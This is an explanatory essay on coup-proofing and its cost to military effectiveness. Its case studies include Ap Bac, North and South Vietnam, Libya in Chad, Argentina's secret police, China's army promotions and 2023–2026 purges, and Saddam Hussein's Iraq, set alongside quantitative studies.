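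Rulers who coup-proof their armies keep decisions at the top and split authority below, so that no general can move several units without permission. In battle, an officer who sees a gap in the enemy's line has to ask headquarters before attacking, and the gap may close before the answer arrives.

Forbidding officers to talk to each other prevents plots, but it also stops them from warning other units that the enemy has moved. If the ruler punishes people for reporting bad news, headquarters will not hear about failures either. Powell cites an example of poor coordination between divided forces from Zaire's Shaba conflicts of the 1970s, when the air force accidentally bombed the government's own ground troops.

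In *Political-Military Relations and the Stability of Arab Regimes*, Brooks (1998) adds that letting armies go into business keeps officers content but can make the armies worse at fighting.

### The battle of Ap Bac

A battle in January 1963 near the South Vietnamese hamlet of Ap Bac, 65 miles south-west of Saigon, shows several of these problems. About 1,200 government troops, with artillery and 13 armoured personnel carriers, attacked some 350 communist guerrillas, who had rifles, a few machine guns and one small mortar. Government commanders planned to close in from three sides, with infantry from the north, the Civil Guard (a provincial force) from the south and the armoured carriers from the south-west.

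The plan required the infantry, the Civil Guard and the armoured carriers to move together, but no officer on the battlefield could make them do so. Colonel Dam, who commanded the infantry division, was in charge of the operation, but the Civil Guard and the carriers were under Major Tho, the province chief, who answered to a different ministry. President Ngo Dinh Diem had separated the two chains of command so that no division commander could use armoured vehicles in a coup.

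The guerrillas let the Civil Guard come within thirty yards before opening fire, and the Guard's advance stopped. Dam ordered Tho three times to send the Guard forward. Tho, who needed these men to govern his province, did nothing. He also refused a subordinate's three requests for permission to attack.

Dam then flew in a reserve company, and the guerrillas brought down four helicopters in about five minutes. The best remaining hope was the armoured company under Captain Ba, whom American advisers considered aggressive, but he stalled because he too needed Tho's approval. When the carriers crossed the last canal, they advanced one at a time and did not coordinate with their infantry, so the guerrillas could fight each one separately. Most of the crews' training had consisted of presidential parades. The Civil Guard had left its artillery observers at base, considering them unnecessary, and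 the shells fell wide all day.

In the late afternoon Dam wanted paratroopers dropped to the east to block the guerrillas' escape. His superior, whom Diem had told to avoid heavy casualties, chose the west. The paratroopers jumped at dusk, missed their target by more than half a mile and landed in front of the guerrillas, who killed 19 of them and withdrew eastwards in good order during the night.

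Bad luck also contributed. Fog delayed the infantry, an American adviser chose a poor landing site for the reserve, and Ba was knocked unconscious for a time inside his vehicle. But the idle Civil Guard and the misplaced parachute drop resulted from arrangements Diem had made or orders he had given to protect himself.

### North and South Vietnam

Talmadge compares the two Vietnams because they were alike in many of the ways that might explain how well an army fights. Both were poor, rural, authoritarian states that had emerged from French rule, and politicians in both interfered constantly in the army. The interference itself was very different:

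| Area | South Vietnam, most units | North Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions | Loyalty came first, and presidents distrusted able officers | Party membership helped a career, but commanders also needed proven skill |
| Training | In the first half of 1969, 66 per cent of combat battalions did none, and 4 per cent did a month or more | Units rehearsed attacks on full-size outlines of the target, sometimes for over a month |
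| Command | The palace gave orders directly to divisions; paratroopers, marines and rangers each had a separate chain | Commanders made the combat decisions, despite a political officer in every unit |
| Information | Informers filled senior staffs, and some generals hesitated to plan operations with their own officers | Units reviewed their mistakes in open meetings, and generals argued about strategy in print |

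Talmadge attributes the contrast to the differing risk of a coup. In South Vietnam, Diem survived an attempted coup in 1960 and an air attack on his palace in 1962 before officers overthrew him in 1963. The generals who followed him had also taken part in plots. North Vietnam had no history of coups, and many of its senior officers were also party leaders.

South Vietnam's 1st Division fought much better than the country's other units. It guarded the area next to the northern border, where the enemy was strongest and from which a coup in Saigon would have been hardest to stage. President Nguyen Van Thieu gave the command to Ngo Quang Truong, a skilled officer with no interest in politics. Truong chose battalion commanders for their record in the field and held regular, realistic exercises. Talmadge, who studied the war's major battles, found the division's performance virtually indistinguishable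 from that of North Vietnamese units.

The 1st Division's case weakens explanations of the outcome based on nationalism or communist zeal, because the division had neither advantage. Experience is harder to rule out. Northern units had gained experience fighting the French, and the 1st Division faced the heaviest infiltration in the country, so both may have improved partly through practice. Thieu also had good reason to trust Truong, who had led the troops that put down a protest movement in the region in 1966. Because Thieu did not have to choose between loyalty and ability in this commander, it is less certain that he could have run the whole army in the same way.

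Government troops usually fight less effectively the farther they are from the capital. *Capital gains* (2026) examines how counterbalancing changes this tendency. If rulers relax their controls in remote areas, where a coup is impractical, distance should reduce the effectiveness of coup-proofed units less than usual, unless the ruler also keeps all the best troops and equipment near the capital.

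### Libya in Chad

South Vietnam was poor and had been at war for much of its existence. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi was rich in oil and had much better weapons than Chad, one of the poorest countries in the world. Yet in 1987 Chadian troops in pick-up trucks armed with anti-tank missiles drove the Libyan army out of most of northern Chad.

Gaddafi rotated and purged commanders often and without warning. According to Powell, he also banned the regular army from having division-level commands. A division headquarters normally coordinates tanks, infantry, artillery and supplies over a wide area. In peacetime, its staff learn each other's habits and which units are reliable. The Libyans had to improvise these headquarters in the field, with officers who had never worked together. Powell cites research that found no mention of a Libyan tactical counterattack in accounts of the war.

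The lack of Libyan counterattacks suggests that command was at fault, not only equipment or courage. A garrison can defend its own position with little outside help, but to organize a counterattack, someone has to notice where the enemy has broken through, take troops from a quieter sector and send them there with artillery support. Fast-moving Chadian columns could therefore attack one Libyan position after another without much fear of counterattack from the others.

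Libya had other handicaps besides coup-proofing. France gave Chad air support, and the Chadian rebels who had scouted and fought alongside the Libyans turned against them in late 1986. Libya's money and modern weapons did not make up for its lack of a working command, but the war does not show how the Libyans would have done against Chad alone.

### Statistical evidence from many wars

Case studies can trace an order from the palace to the battlefield, but researchers may pick cases that suit their argument. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, therefore compared opposing sides in battles throughout that period. They argued that coup-proofing reduces leadership, initiative and coordination, but that its effect depends on how much the opponent does it too, since two badly run armies may be evenly matched. According to Powell's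 summary, the more heavily coup-proofed side suffered higher casualties than its adversary.

Their measure of coup-proofing, the effective number of forces, leaves out promotions and training. If rulers who divide their forces usually restrict training as well, the estimate combines the effects of both.

Casualties are also an uncertain guide to how well an army fought. At Ap Bac, the guerrillas held off an attacking government force over three times their size and left when they chose to, but the casualty figures would make the government the more effective side. Talmadge puts the government's dead at 63, about a twentieth of its force, and the guerrillas' at an estimated 100, more than a quarter of theirs. On those figures, the government lost 0.63 men for each guerrilla killed.

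Such errors would partly cancel out over many battles if they were random, but they may not be. Diem told his commanders to avoid losses, and Tho kept his men out of the fight to preserve them. If coup-proofed armies often hang back like this, their casualties will be low because they avoid fighting, and coup-proofing will harm their wartime performance more than the casualty figures suggest.

In *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (2018), Narang and Talmadge answered thirteen questions about each country's armed forces at the time of a war and compared the answers with whether the country won or lost, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*. The questions included whether the country had ever had a coup, whether an intelligence service watched the army, and whether soldiers received extensive political education. States that coup-proofed, or whose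 armies had a large role in internal affairs, were substantially less likely to win, even after Narang and Talmadge controlled for regime type and material strength.

Several of these questions would have the same answer for North and South Vietnam, because the North also educated its soldiers politically and had security police watch its officers. A past coup is a sign that a ruler has reason to be afraid, but it doesn't show what he did about it. The result is therefore better evidence that countries with troubled relations between rulers and soldiers lose wars than that any particular method of control makes them lose.

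Both studies can include only wars that took place. In his 2012 dissertation, Powell found that coup-proofing discourages leaders from starting international disputes. Those who start wars anyway may choose weak opponents, which would hide some of the damage coup-proofing does to battlefield performance. Coup-proofed states may also invite attack by looking weak, which would exaggerate the damage.

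#### Unequal treatment of ethnic groups

Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) covers 250 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Lyall scores each army on how the state treated the soldiers' ethnic groups before the war. A group scores 0 if the state treated its members as full citizens, 0.5 if it discriminated against them and 1 if it used violence against them. The army's score is the average of these, weighted by each group's share of the troops. For example, an army with 60 per cent full citizens, 30 per cent from a group facing discrimination and 10 per cent from a repressed group scores (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.25.

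Lyall finds that armies with higher scores fought worse. They were more likely to lose more men than they killed, to suffer mass desertion or defection, and to post units behind the lines to shoot soldiers who retreated. Lyall's explanation, unlike Talmadge's, is that soldiers whose state has mistreated their families have less reason to risk their lives for it, however well it trains them. Commanders who expect these soldiers to run also avoid manoeuvres that would give them the chance.

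An army drawn entirely from the favoured group would score 0. Ethnic stacking raises the score when that group is too small to fill the ranks and the ruler has to conscript people he excludes from power. Quinlivan's arithmetic suggests that a small ruling minority with a serious foreign enemy is usually in this position. The finding limits McMahon and Slantchev's argument that stacking should go with better performance in war. Their argument could hold for a small elite force, but probably not for a mass army in which favoured officers command resentful conscripts.

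Rulers discriminate against ethnic groups for many reasons besides fear of a coup, including prejudice and competition for land. Lyall's result is therefore evidence about the harm ethnic inequality does to an army, whatever caused the inequality.

### Other means of defence

Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that rulers who weaken their armies to prevent coups get less fighting power for the money they spend on conventional forces, so they form alliances and pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to compensate. These weapons suit a ruler who fears a coup because a small trusted unit can guard them and they are of little use in staging one.

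Alliances could also encourage coup-proofing, because a ruler with a powerful protector can divide his army at less risk. South Vietnam fits this explanation well. Talmadge argues that American protection removed the threat most likely to make its leaders reform, and that poor performance tended to bring in more American help. When that help ended after 1973, the army collapsed within two years. If coup-proofed states do find substitutes for an effective army, counting their defeats misses some of the harm from coup-proofing, including the spending on weapons and the dependence on an ally.

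### Can a ruler have both control and a capable army?

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2020 that rulers can sometimes protect themselves from coups without making their armies weaker in war. Paying officers well, for instance, need not interfere with how they train or command. In principle, a separate guard in the capital need not interfere either. Saudi Arabia had such a guard and still gave its front-line units the best weapons.

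Talmadge doubts that a ruler who badly fears a coup would rely on a separate guard alone. Even a very good paramilitary force cannot be sure of beating a capable professional army, so rulers with large guards usually restrict the army too. They may also refuse to risk the guard in battle. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire kept his better-trained presidential troops out of the Shaba conflicts and the first Congo war while the regular army failed. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, therefore treats the effects of such forces as dependent on how great a coup threat the ruler faces. A secure ruler could send the guard to the front, but one who fears a coup holds it back and has to fight with the army he has weakened.

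Reiter also argues that party armies can be both loyal and capable. North Vietnam's army is a good example, though its system of dual command caused friction. From 1952, political officers had to approve orders even in small units. As the war against the South grew, these officers lost this power in practice, and a few reliable reports describe commanders shooting their political officers. The government abolished the system after the war.

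Whether this counts against Talmadge depends partly on how coup-proofing is defined. If it includes political officers and party membership, North Vietnam coup-proofed heavily and still fought well. Talmadge argues that the party had made a coup so unlikely that its leaders did not need the damaging methods. Reiter's view offers some hope that a ruler who fears a coup and has no strong party can borrow the party's methods. Talmadge's suggests that those methods were harmless because officers already accepted party control, and that this ruler would lack such officers. Even an established party does not guarantee that an army will fight well, since China's army fought well against the United States in 1950 and India in 1962 but poorly against Vietnam in 1979.

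Reiter's third argument is that a grave foreign threat may lead rulers to relax their controls. Stalin's army followed coup-prevention practices from 1937 to 1941. As Germany became the greater danger, Stalin pushed for practices better suited to war, and the army improved, helped by Allied aid. Saddam Hussein likewise gave some commanders more freedom late in the war with Iran. Relaxing controls may also be safer in wartime, since Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find a lower risk of coups during long wars between states.

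A ruler can undo some controls much faster than others. He can let a general act without permission from one day to the next, but he cannot quickly replace the experienced colonels he has shot, or give a division six months of exercises while the enemy is advancing. Talmadge expects even a pressing foreign threat to change a coup-proofed army only slowly and in part. The type of threat also matters, because soldiers may defect in a revolt, as Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, but most officers have little wish to join a foreign invader.

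### How much of the cost comes from coup-proofing?

Weak states may fight badly and coup-proof heavily without one causing the other. This is hard to rule out because Talmadge's theory predicts the most damaging controls where political institutions are weak and soldiers have a history of conflict with rulers. A government with weak institutions is also likely to collect taxes poorly, lose supplies to theft and struggle to keep equipment working, so its army might fight badly even if its ruler did not fear a coup. Zimbabwe spent an estimated 68 per cent of its military budget on personnel allowances, and most of its military vehicles did not run. The allowances may have bought the officers' loyalty at the expense of spare parts, or the government may have been short of money and badly run.

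Narang and Talmadge control for regime type and material strength, but this solves only part of this problem, because two dictatorships with equal populations and industries can differ greatly in how honestly they run their armies. In *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival*, Sudduth proposes that leaders hold back from coup-proofing in general, not only purges, when the risk of a coup is high. If she is right, the most heavily coup-proofed states are not simply the most unstable ones, and instability explains less of their poor record in war.

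Comparisons within one country are more informative, since they hold the state's general weakness roughly constant. The 1st Division served the same South Vietnamese government as the units that failed at Ap Bac. In the early battles of the Iran–Iraq war, Iranian regulars whom the United States had trained under the Shah were noticeably more skilled tactically than the revolutionary volunteers beside them. Both comparisons suggest that policy matters a good deal, although neither government assigned its units at random.

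The way an army fails can also help show whether coup-proofing is to blame. Coup-proofing should hurt an army most when several units have to cooperate, whereas poverty and corruption should weaken it at every task, including holding a trench. Libya's lack of counterattacks and Tho's refusal to obey Dam both point to coup-proofing. But at Ap Bac some soldiers also hid in ditches and fired without aiming, and a crew mixed its flamethrower fuel wrongly. Restricted training could explain these failures, but so could ordinary neglect, especially since the Americans had provided the means to train and many commanders made excuses not to.

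The evidence that coup-proofing harms wartime performance is strongest for divided command, where a ruler's precautions directly stopped units from acting together. For promotions and training, some of the measured harm probably comes from badly governed states that would have neglected their armies anyway. The statistical studies combine all of these controls, so their estimates don't reliably show how much a ruler would gain by removing any one of them.

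## Laboratory experiments and officers' career records

Studies that compare whole countries have trouble separating the effects of a ruler's choice of commanders from those of a weak state. Laboratory experiments and officers' career records give more direct evidence about that choice. In an experiment, the researcher decides which leaders can be overthrown, so that risk does not depend on how weak the state is. Career records show which officers were promoted and which were not. But participants in an experiment do not risk prison or death, and career records contain only rough signs of ability and loyalty.

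### A coup game

Bausch (2018), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, had participants play a game in which a group's leader chose a general each round to fight a war. Everyone in the group gained equally from a victory and received something even after a defeat. The leader received an extra reward for holding office. The generals differed in their chance of winning, and some belonged to the leader's subgroup, which gave them less reason to rebel.

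The game had three versions. In one, the general could attempt a coup with a fixed chance of success. In another, the group elected its leaders, and in the third, the leader could not lose office. Leaders at risk of a coup were more likely than leaders in the other two versions to choose a loyal general over a more capable one.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a victory gives each member 10 points and a defeat gives each 4, and staying in office gives the leader another 12. The best general is an outsider who wins 80 per cent of wars but will attempt a coup, which succeeds half the time. A general from the leader's subgroup wins only half of all wars but stays loyal. The leader can expect 14.8 points with the outsider (8.8 from the war and 6 from office) and 19 with the loyal general (7 from the war and 12 from office). The leader therefore does better with the loyal general, while everyone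 else loses 1.8 points on average. If the leader could not lose office, the outsider would be the better choice for everybody.

In a second experiment, generals gained experience from each battle, whether they won or lost. Leaders who faced coups rotated command more so that no general became too strong, and the group lost the benefit of an experienced commander. But the participants who played generals were less calculating than the theory assumes, as their decisions to attempt a coup had little to do with how likely it was to succeed.

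Leaders' choices were not purely calculating either. Leaders who faced coups had no reason to pass over the ablest general when that general came from their own subgroup, yet they chose the ablest only 92.4 per cent of the time. Leaders in the other two versions came closer to 100 per cent. Those who faced coups may have avoided generals who had already tried to overthrow them. Some of their poor choices were probably ordinary errors, since elected leaders also made 21 poor choices, six of them by one person.

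The experiment is good evidence that the possibility of a coup is enough to make people weaken their own side, even if they have no history of ethnic conflict or political violence. It is much weaker evidence of how far a real ruler would go. Bausch made war certain in every round, which gave leaders more reason than most rulers have to appoint the ablest general. But leaders never lost office for losing a war, which gave them less reason to do so. They also had less to fear from a coup than a dictator, who may be shot, because they kept their earnings from the war even if they were deposed.

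In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups depend on disagreement about the enemy. In the experiment, everybody knew the odds, and leaders guarded against coups anyway. McMahon and Slantchev could reply that these leaders controlled only who commanded and could not ration weapons, which is the remedy their model implies.

### Argentina's secret police

The armed forces that ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983 used an army unit, Intelligence Battalion 601, as their main secret police. Its agents spied on, kidnapped and tortured people they suspected of subversion, and killed many of them. To find out which officers joined it, Scharpf and Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, compiled the career records of all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion.

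Their measure of ability is an officer's place in the graduating class, converted to a scale on which 0 is the best cadet and 100 the worst:

graduation rank = 100 × (place − 1) / (class size − 1).

A cadet who came 26th in a class of 101 would score 25. About four-fifths of the final grade came from academic work and military leadership, and the rest from athletics and discipline.

An otherwise average infantry officer who graduated at the top of the class had a 2.5 per cent chance of serving in the battalion (margin of error 2 to 4 per cent). For one who graduated at the bottom, the chance was 9 per cent (5 to 14 per cent), or 3.6 times as high. Still, more than nine in ten of the weakest graduates never joined, so a poor record alone seldom led an officer into the secret police.

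Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the pattern to the army's promotion system, under which officers had to retire if they were passed over too often. Weak graduates were less likely to get the advanced training that led to senior rank, and more likely to have to leave. Officers with good prospects avoided secret police work because it was unpleasant, so those who did it faced less competition for promotion. Officers could state each year where they wished to serve, but the general staff decided. Those who joined the battalion stayed in the army an average of 16 months longer than classmates with similar grades who did not, and they retired at higher ranks.

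Two further results suggest that the regime knew how to use such people. In the battalion's early years, its leaders tended to assign the weakest graduates to the department that carried out the kidnappings. Inside the battalion, academy grades no longer predicted who won promotion, perhaps because superiors who had poor records of their own preferred subordinates who would not outshine them.

The argument for weak officers' loyalty is that those who face dismissal need to please their superiors, while officers with good prospects elsewhere can evade an ugly order or sit out a crisis. This resembles Zakharov's model, but Scharpf and Gläßel add a reason for weak officers to volunteer, so a ruler does not have to look for them.

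However, the study measures who joined and what they gained, not whether they were loyal. Hope of promotion should make agents work hard while the regime looks secure, but it is a weaker reason to stand by a regime that may not last long enough to promote them. At that point, agents might stay loyal because they fear punishment if the regime falls, and several officers involved in the repression did face discharge after the dictatorship fell. The records cannot separate the two motives. They also concern repression of civilians by a unit that answered to the army's own leaders, so they are only indirect evidence about guarding a ruler against the army.

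Another explanation is possible, because the general staff had a part in appointments. Commanders asked to give up an officer may have kept their best. The effect on the battalion would be the same, but its members would have had less reason to be grateful.

Scharpf and Gläßel expect the pattern to be weaker where several intelligence agencies compete, because each chief then wants capable agents to outdo the others. Quinlivan found such competition in the most thoroughly coup-proofed states, so the pattern may not hold there. Argentina put weak officers in the battalion and left the strong ones where they were, so it did not have to accept a less able army in exchange for a loyal secret police.

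### Promotions in the Chinese army

China's People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, not the state, and the party's Central Military Commission appoints its senior officers. In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Mattingly (2022) collected the career records of 1,231 senior officers and analysed 674 who served between 1978 and 2019.

Mattingly counts an officer as tied to a top leader if the officer served in a military region or district while the future leader held a party or defence post there. Xi Jinping, for example, was governor of Fujian province from 1999 to 2002. When the provincial government planned to halve its staff, he promised the region's commanders that the defence forces would escape the cuts. He later promoted one of the region's staff officers to a senior command. The signs of competence are a degree or academy training and experience of combat since 1949.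 All of these were associated with a better chance of becoming a full member of the party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 people:

| Officer's background | Difference in chance of membership | After allowing for other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to a top leader | +19 points | +15 points |
| College or academy training | +13 points | +9 points |
| Combat experience | +31 points | +24 points |

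An officer with none of these advantages had a chance of roughly one in five or less, so each made a substantial difference. Mattingly stresses how much ties matter even in an army that has tried to become more professional. But the largest figure is for combat experience, and there is no sign here that leaders had to choose between ties and combat experience. If officers with ties had been much less qualified than their rivals, controlling for training and combat should have raised the estimate for ties. It fell, although the other characteristics in the calculation may be partly responsible.

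Mattingly's main argument is that the balance shifts with the threat. He identifies two periods of domestic threat: the late 1980s, when there were protests and leadership splits, and 2012, when the politician Bo Xilai challenged the leadership. In these periods, 39 per cent of the generals on the Central Committee had ties to a top leader, compared with 21 per cent at other times. The main foreign threat came in the late 1990s, when China and the United States came close to a clash over Taiwan. At that time, 23 per cent of the generals had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6 per cent in other periods.

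These changes involve few people. Officers have recently held about a fifth of the Central Committee's seats, or around 40. At that size, the rise from 21 to 39 per cent means about seven more generals with ties, and the rise from 6 to 23 per cent means about seven more veterans. *The asymmetric trade-off in Chinese officer promotion*, an online replication, raises a simpler possible explanation for the result on foreign threats. Junior officers who fought Vietnam in 1979 became old enough for the top ranks about twenty years later, when tension over Taiwan was high.

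Mattingly's results depend heavily on which years count as threatening. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced his results with his data, then used other data to define the periods of threat. The finding on domestic threats changed in size and even in direction, while the finding on foreign threats varied in strength but usually kept its direction. Mattingly (2024), in *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, doubts the quality of the alternative data and argues that choosing the periods takes knowledge of Chinese politics, though he grants that threats are hard to measure.

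Knowledge of the case is probably a better guide than a general dataset to whether China's leaders felt threatened, but it risks circularity. Mattingly calls 2012 a threatening time partly because Xi was purging rivals and consolidating power. Promoting loyal generals is another way of consolidating power, so the threat and the response are not fully independent.

The theory is also meant for regimes whose army is closely tied to a ruling party and that face no armed rebellion. A government fighting rebels needs capable officers against a domestic threat too.

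### The removals of 2023 to 2026

Mattingly's data end before China's largest removal of senior officers for decades. The first removals were over corruption, especially in buying equipment for the Rocket Force, which controls the country's missiles. Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, and he and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, later received suspended death sentences. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Miao Hua, the army's top political officer. Both had served in Fujian when Xi worked there.

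In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's other vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, another member. In June the national legislature removed six generals (Zhang, 2026, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*), who thereby lost their protection from arrest. In August it dismissed Zhang Youxia and Liu from the state commission, leaving two active members out of seven, one of them Xi (AsiaOne, 2026, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*). The party expelled both men in September. It expelled 33 people on 29 October, and five of the commission's seats were still empty in early November (Mann, 2026, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimates that China has probably purged more than 100 senior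 commanders since 2022 (cited in Li, 2026, *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*).

The official charges against Zhang Youxia and Liu were disloyalty and corruption. The charges included forming cliques and factions, an accusation that Ruberry (2026), in *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’*, calls unprecedented. The army's newspaper accused them of undermining the party's absolute leadership over the military.

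The corruption charges are credible. In *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, Mattingly describes how Xu Caihou, a vice-chairman of the commission under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, sold promotions and kept the cash in boxes labelled with the buyers' names. But so many officers had paid for their rank that investigators could probably have found a case against most of them. Proof of guilt therefore does not explain why Xi targeted these generals, or why he acted when he did.

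Disloyalty is a harder charge to assess, because no evidence of a plot is public. Zhang Youxia was the son of a close friend of Xi's father, and observers had long considered him Xi's closest ally in the army. He may have been disloyal, or he may only have gathered enough followers to be dangerous if he turned against Xi. In the second case, Xi acted before the party congress of late 2027, where observers expect him to begin a fourth term. This fits Sudduth's finding that rulers purge when they are strong.

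A third reading is that factions within the army were fighting each other. The security scholar James Char, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), says that protégés of both Miao Hua and Zhang Youxia have been purged. If one faction had beaten the other, the winner's members should have kept their posts. The two groups may still have denounced each other, with Xi accepting the accusations from both. Either way, Xi has gained, because neither network can now limit his choice of commanders.

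#### What is known about readiness

China has not fought a war since 1979, so nobody can observe how the removals would affect its army in battle. The army has continued its weapons tests and increasingly complex exercises, and dozens of less senior officers have moved into the vacant posts. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior positions.

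The China analyst Ruby Osman told The Straits Times that the military had shielded routine operations from the turmoil, but that the turmoil would probably cause problems for complex ones, including a full-scale attack on Taiwan. This is plausible, because such an attack would require the navy, air force, missile units and army to act together under commanders who know each other. The removals also deprived China of some of its last generals with combat experience. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, says that removing corrupt officers makes the military stronger. He could be right about the Rocket Force, where corrupt purchasing might result in missiles that do not work, even if the loss of commanders does harm elsewhere.

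A 2025 paper from RAND, an American research institute, argues that the Chinese army exists mainly to keep the party in power, not to prepare for war. Mattingly was more optimistic in his earlier study of factions. He expected professionalism to grow under Xi and advised American officials not to assume that corruption in China's army was as severe as in Russia's. The cases since then suggest that corruption was at least more persistent than he thought.

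### A general rule or a response to particular threats?

The loyalty–competence trade-off makes one claim about rulers and another about officers. The first, that rulers give up ability when subordinates could overthrow them, has reasonable support. In Bausch's experiment, leaders gave up ability mainly when coups were possible. Mattingly's evidence also supports the claim, but it rests on a few promotions in disputed periods and does not show that the loyal generals were less able than those they displaced.

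None of these studies directly tests whether able officers are less loyal. Bausch built a difference in loyalty into the game. Scharpf and Gläßel give a good reason to expect such a difference in work that able people avoid, but that reason applies less to commanding a division, a job ambitious officers want. If the trade-off between ability and loyalty comes from career prospects, it should be stronger in secret police forces than in prestigious commands.

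Hu Jintao's army is evidence that promotions can reward something other than competence or loyalty to the ruler. Officers with career ties to Xu Caihou were more than 50 percentage points more likely than average to become full generals, although they were about 50 points less likely to have seen combat. They owed their rank to Xu rather than Hu, who twice ordered the army to investigate one of Xu's associates without result. Hu had given up competence and gained little loyalty in return, so a successor could improve both, at least for a time, by breaking up the trade in promotions.

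Xi seems to have tried this, and from 2012 officers rose to the top through ties to him rather than to the vice-chairmen. Yet He Weidong and Miao Hua fell despite such ties, as did Zhang Youxia, who had both Xi's friendship and a combat record. A past connection evidently did not settle whether a general was loyal once he held a powerful post. The next appointments to the commission, which Char does not expect before the 2027 congress, will show whether Xi now prefers officers with too small a following to threaten him. Combat experience will help little in judging their competence, because hardly any serving officers have it.

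## Saddam Hussein's Iraq as seen from inside

Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the best documented case of coup-proofing, because his government left behind hundreds of thousands of files when it fell in 2003 and many of its commanders later agreed to talk. Both the files and the commanders' accounts need to be treated with caution.

### Captured files and defeated generals

After the invasion, United States Joint Forces Command wanted to know how the losing side had seen the war, and Kevin Woods and a small team spent two years finding out. Their report, the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), draws on interviews with generals, ministers and Saddam's private secretary, and on almost 700 of the nearly 600,000 captured files, including recordings of Saddam's meetings. For *Saddam's War*, Woods, Murray and colleagues (2009) interviewed Lieutenant General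 Raad Hamdani, who had commanded a Republican Guard corps in 2003, about the earlier war with Iran. *Saddam's Generals* (Woods, Murray and colleagues, 2011) added other officers, including a head of military intelligence's Iran section and a navy chief, according to Small Wars Journal.

These men had reasons not to be fully truthful. Some were in American custody and wanted to seem harmless or helpful. The interviewers noticed that Ali Hassan al-Majid, the cousin of Saddam known as Chemical Ali, remembered everything very well except his own decisions. Defeated generals also have an interest in blaming a dictator who would not listen. Woods and colleagues modelled their work on a 1946 programme in which German generals explained the Second World War to American historians. That precedent is awkward because many of those generals blamed Hitler for mistakes they had shared.

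Hamdani spoke to the first team for more than 20 hours, and its members found him honest. But much of the detail about the Guard in 2003 comes from him, and he usually presents himself as the officer who foresaw the disaster. Other statements are based on intelligence reports that are still secret, so outsiders cannot check who made those statements.

Some stories have also been exaggerated in retelling. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis reports that Saddam denounced 66 senior members of the ruling Baath Party at a meeting in July 1979 and had all of them executed. Other histories report that about 22 were executed and most of the rest were imprisoned.

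Orders and tapes from the time are more reliable evidence, since nobody made them with American readers in mind. Officers' reports to their superiors are less reliable. In March 2003 the army announced that a party militia had destroyed seven enemy vehicles and driven off an attack, but the battle did not happen as described. Captured reports like this are useful for showing what officers thought it wise to write, but they are poor evidence of what happened.

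### From the border to the palace

Saddam placed his forces in rings around Baghdad, with the units he trusted least on the outside. The regular army, which was the largest force and had the longest record of coups, held the outermost ring.

The Baath Party intended its militia, the Popular Army, as a mass alternative to the regular army. It also allowed civilian officials, including Saddam, to wear generals' uniforms. The militia had no defensive ring of its own, and though it could watch a neighbourhood, it could not have stopped an armoured brigade. During the war with Iran it grew to perhaps 650,000 lightly armed men, who guarded rear areas and quiet parts of the front. When the Iranians attacked them, they often collapsed and surrendered in large numbers.

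The Republican Guard protected Saddam from the regular army. It stood between the army and the capital and had the best tanks. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis dates the Guard to the war with Iran, but Quinlivan traces it to a small force in the capital before 1968, which Saddam restaffed with party members and men from Tikrit, his home town. Quinlivan's version is more convincing, because the Guard was already fighting in Iran in the first weeks of the war.

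By 2003 Saddam did not trust the Republican Guard inside Baghdad either. Only the Special Republican Guard, about 15,000 men screened by the security services, could enter the city, and the army was not even allowed to own maps of it. The Special Republican Guard usually worked in companies and platoons, so its commander seldom had a large force in one place. Bodyguards, mostly from Saddam's own tribe and neighbouring tribes, stayed with him.

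Saddam more likely created the Special Republican Guard in response to the defeat and revolts of 1991 than to the failed coups of the 1990s, which the Joint Center for Operational Analysis gives as the reason. Quinlivan cites a press report of the new unit from January 1992, which is probably too early for those coups to have prompted it. The later plots, at least one of which involved members of the ordinary Republican Guard, may explain why Saddam kept strengthening the unit.

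Each new ring protected Saddam from the one outside it, but it also put another armed force closer to him. He could not keep adding rings, so at the centre he relied on his choice of commander. In 2003 his cousin Barzan Abd al-Ghafur headed the Special Republican Guard. A colleague explained that Barzan was neither clever enough to threaten the regime nor brave enough to join anyone else's plot. Barzan called the post the most dangerous in the regime, said he had felt sick when Saddam ordered him to take it, and spent most of the war in hiding.

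### The services that watched them

In June 1973, when Saddam was still second in command, the party's security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the regime. He took the defence and interior ministers hostage and planned to have President Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr killed at Baghdad airport on his return from abroad. The president's plane was late, and Kzar apparently concluded that someone had betrayed him. He fled towards Iran with his hostages, but the authorities caught him before he could cross the border. Kzar had planned poorly and had little political support, but Quinlivan judges that being the only security chief almost made up for both.

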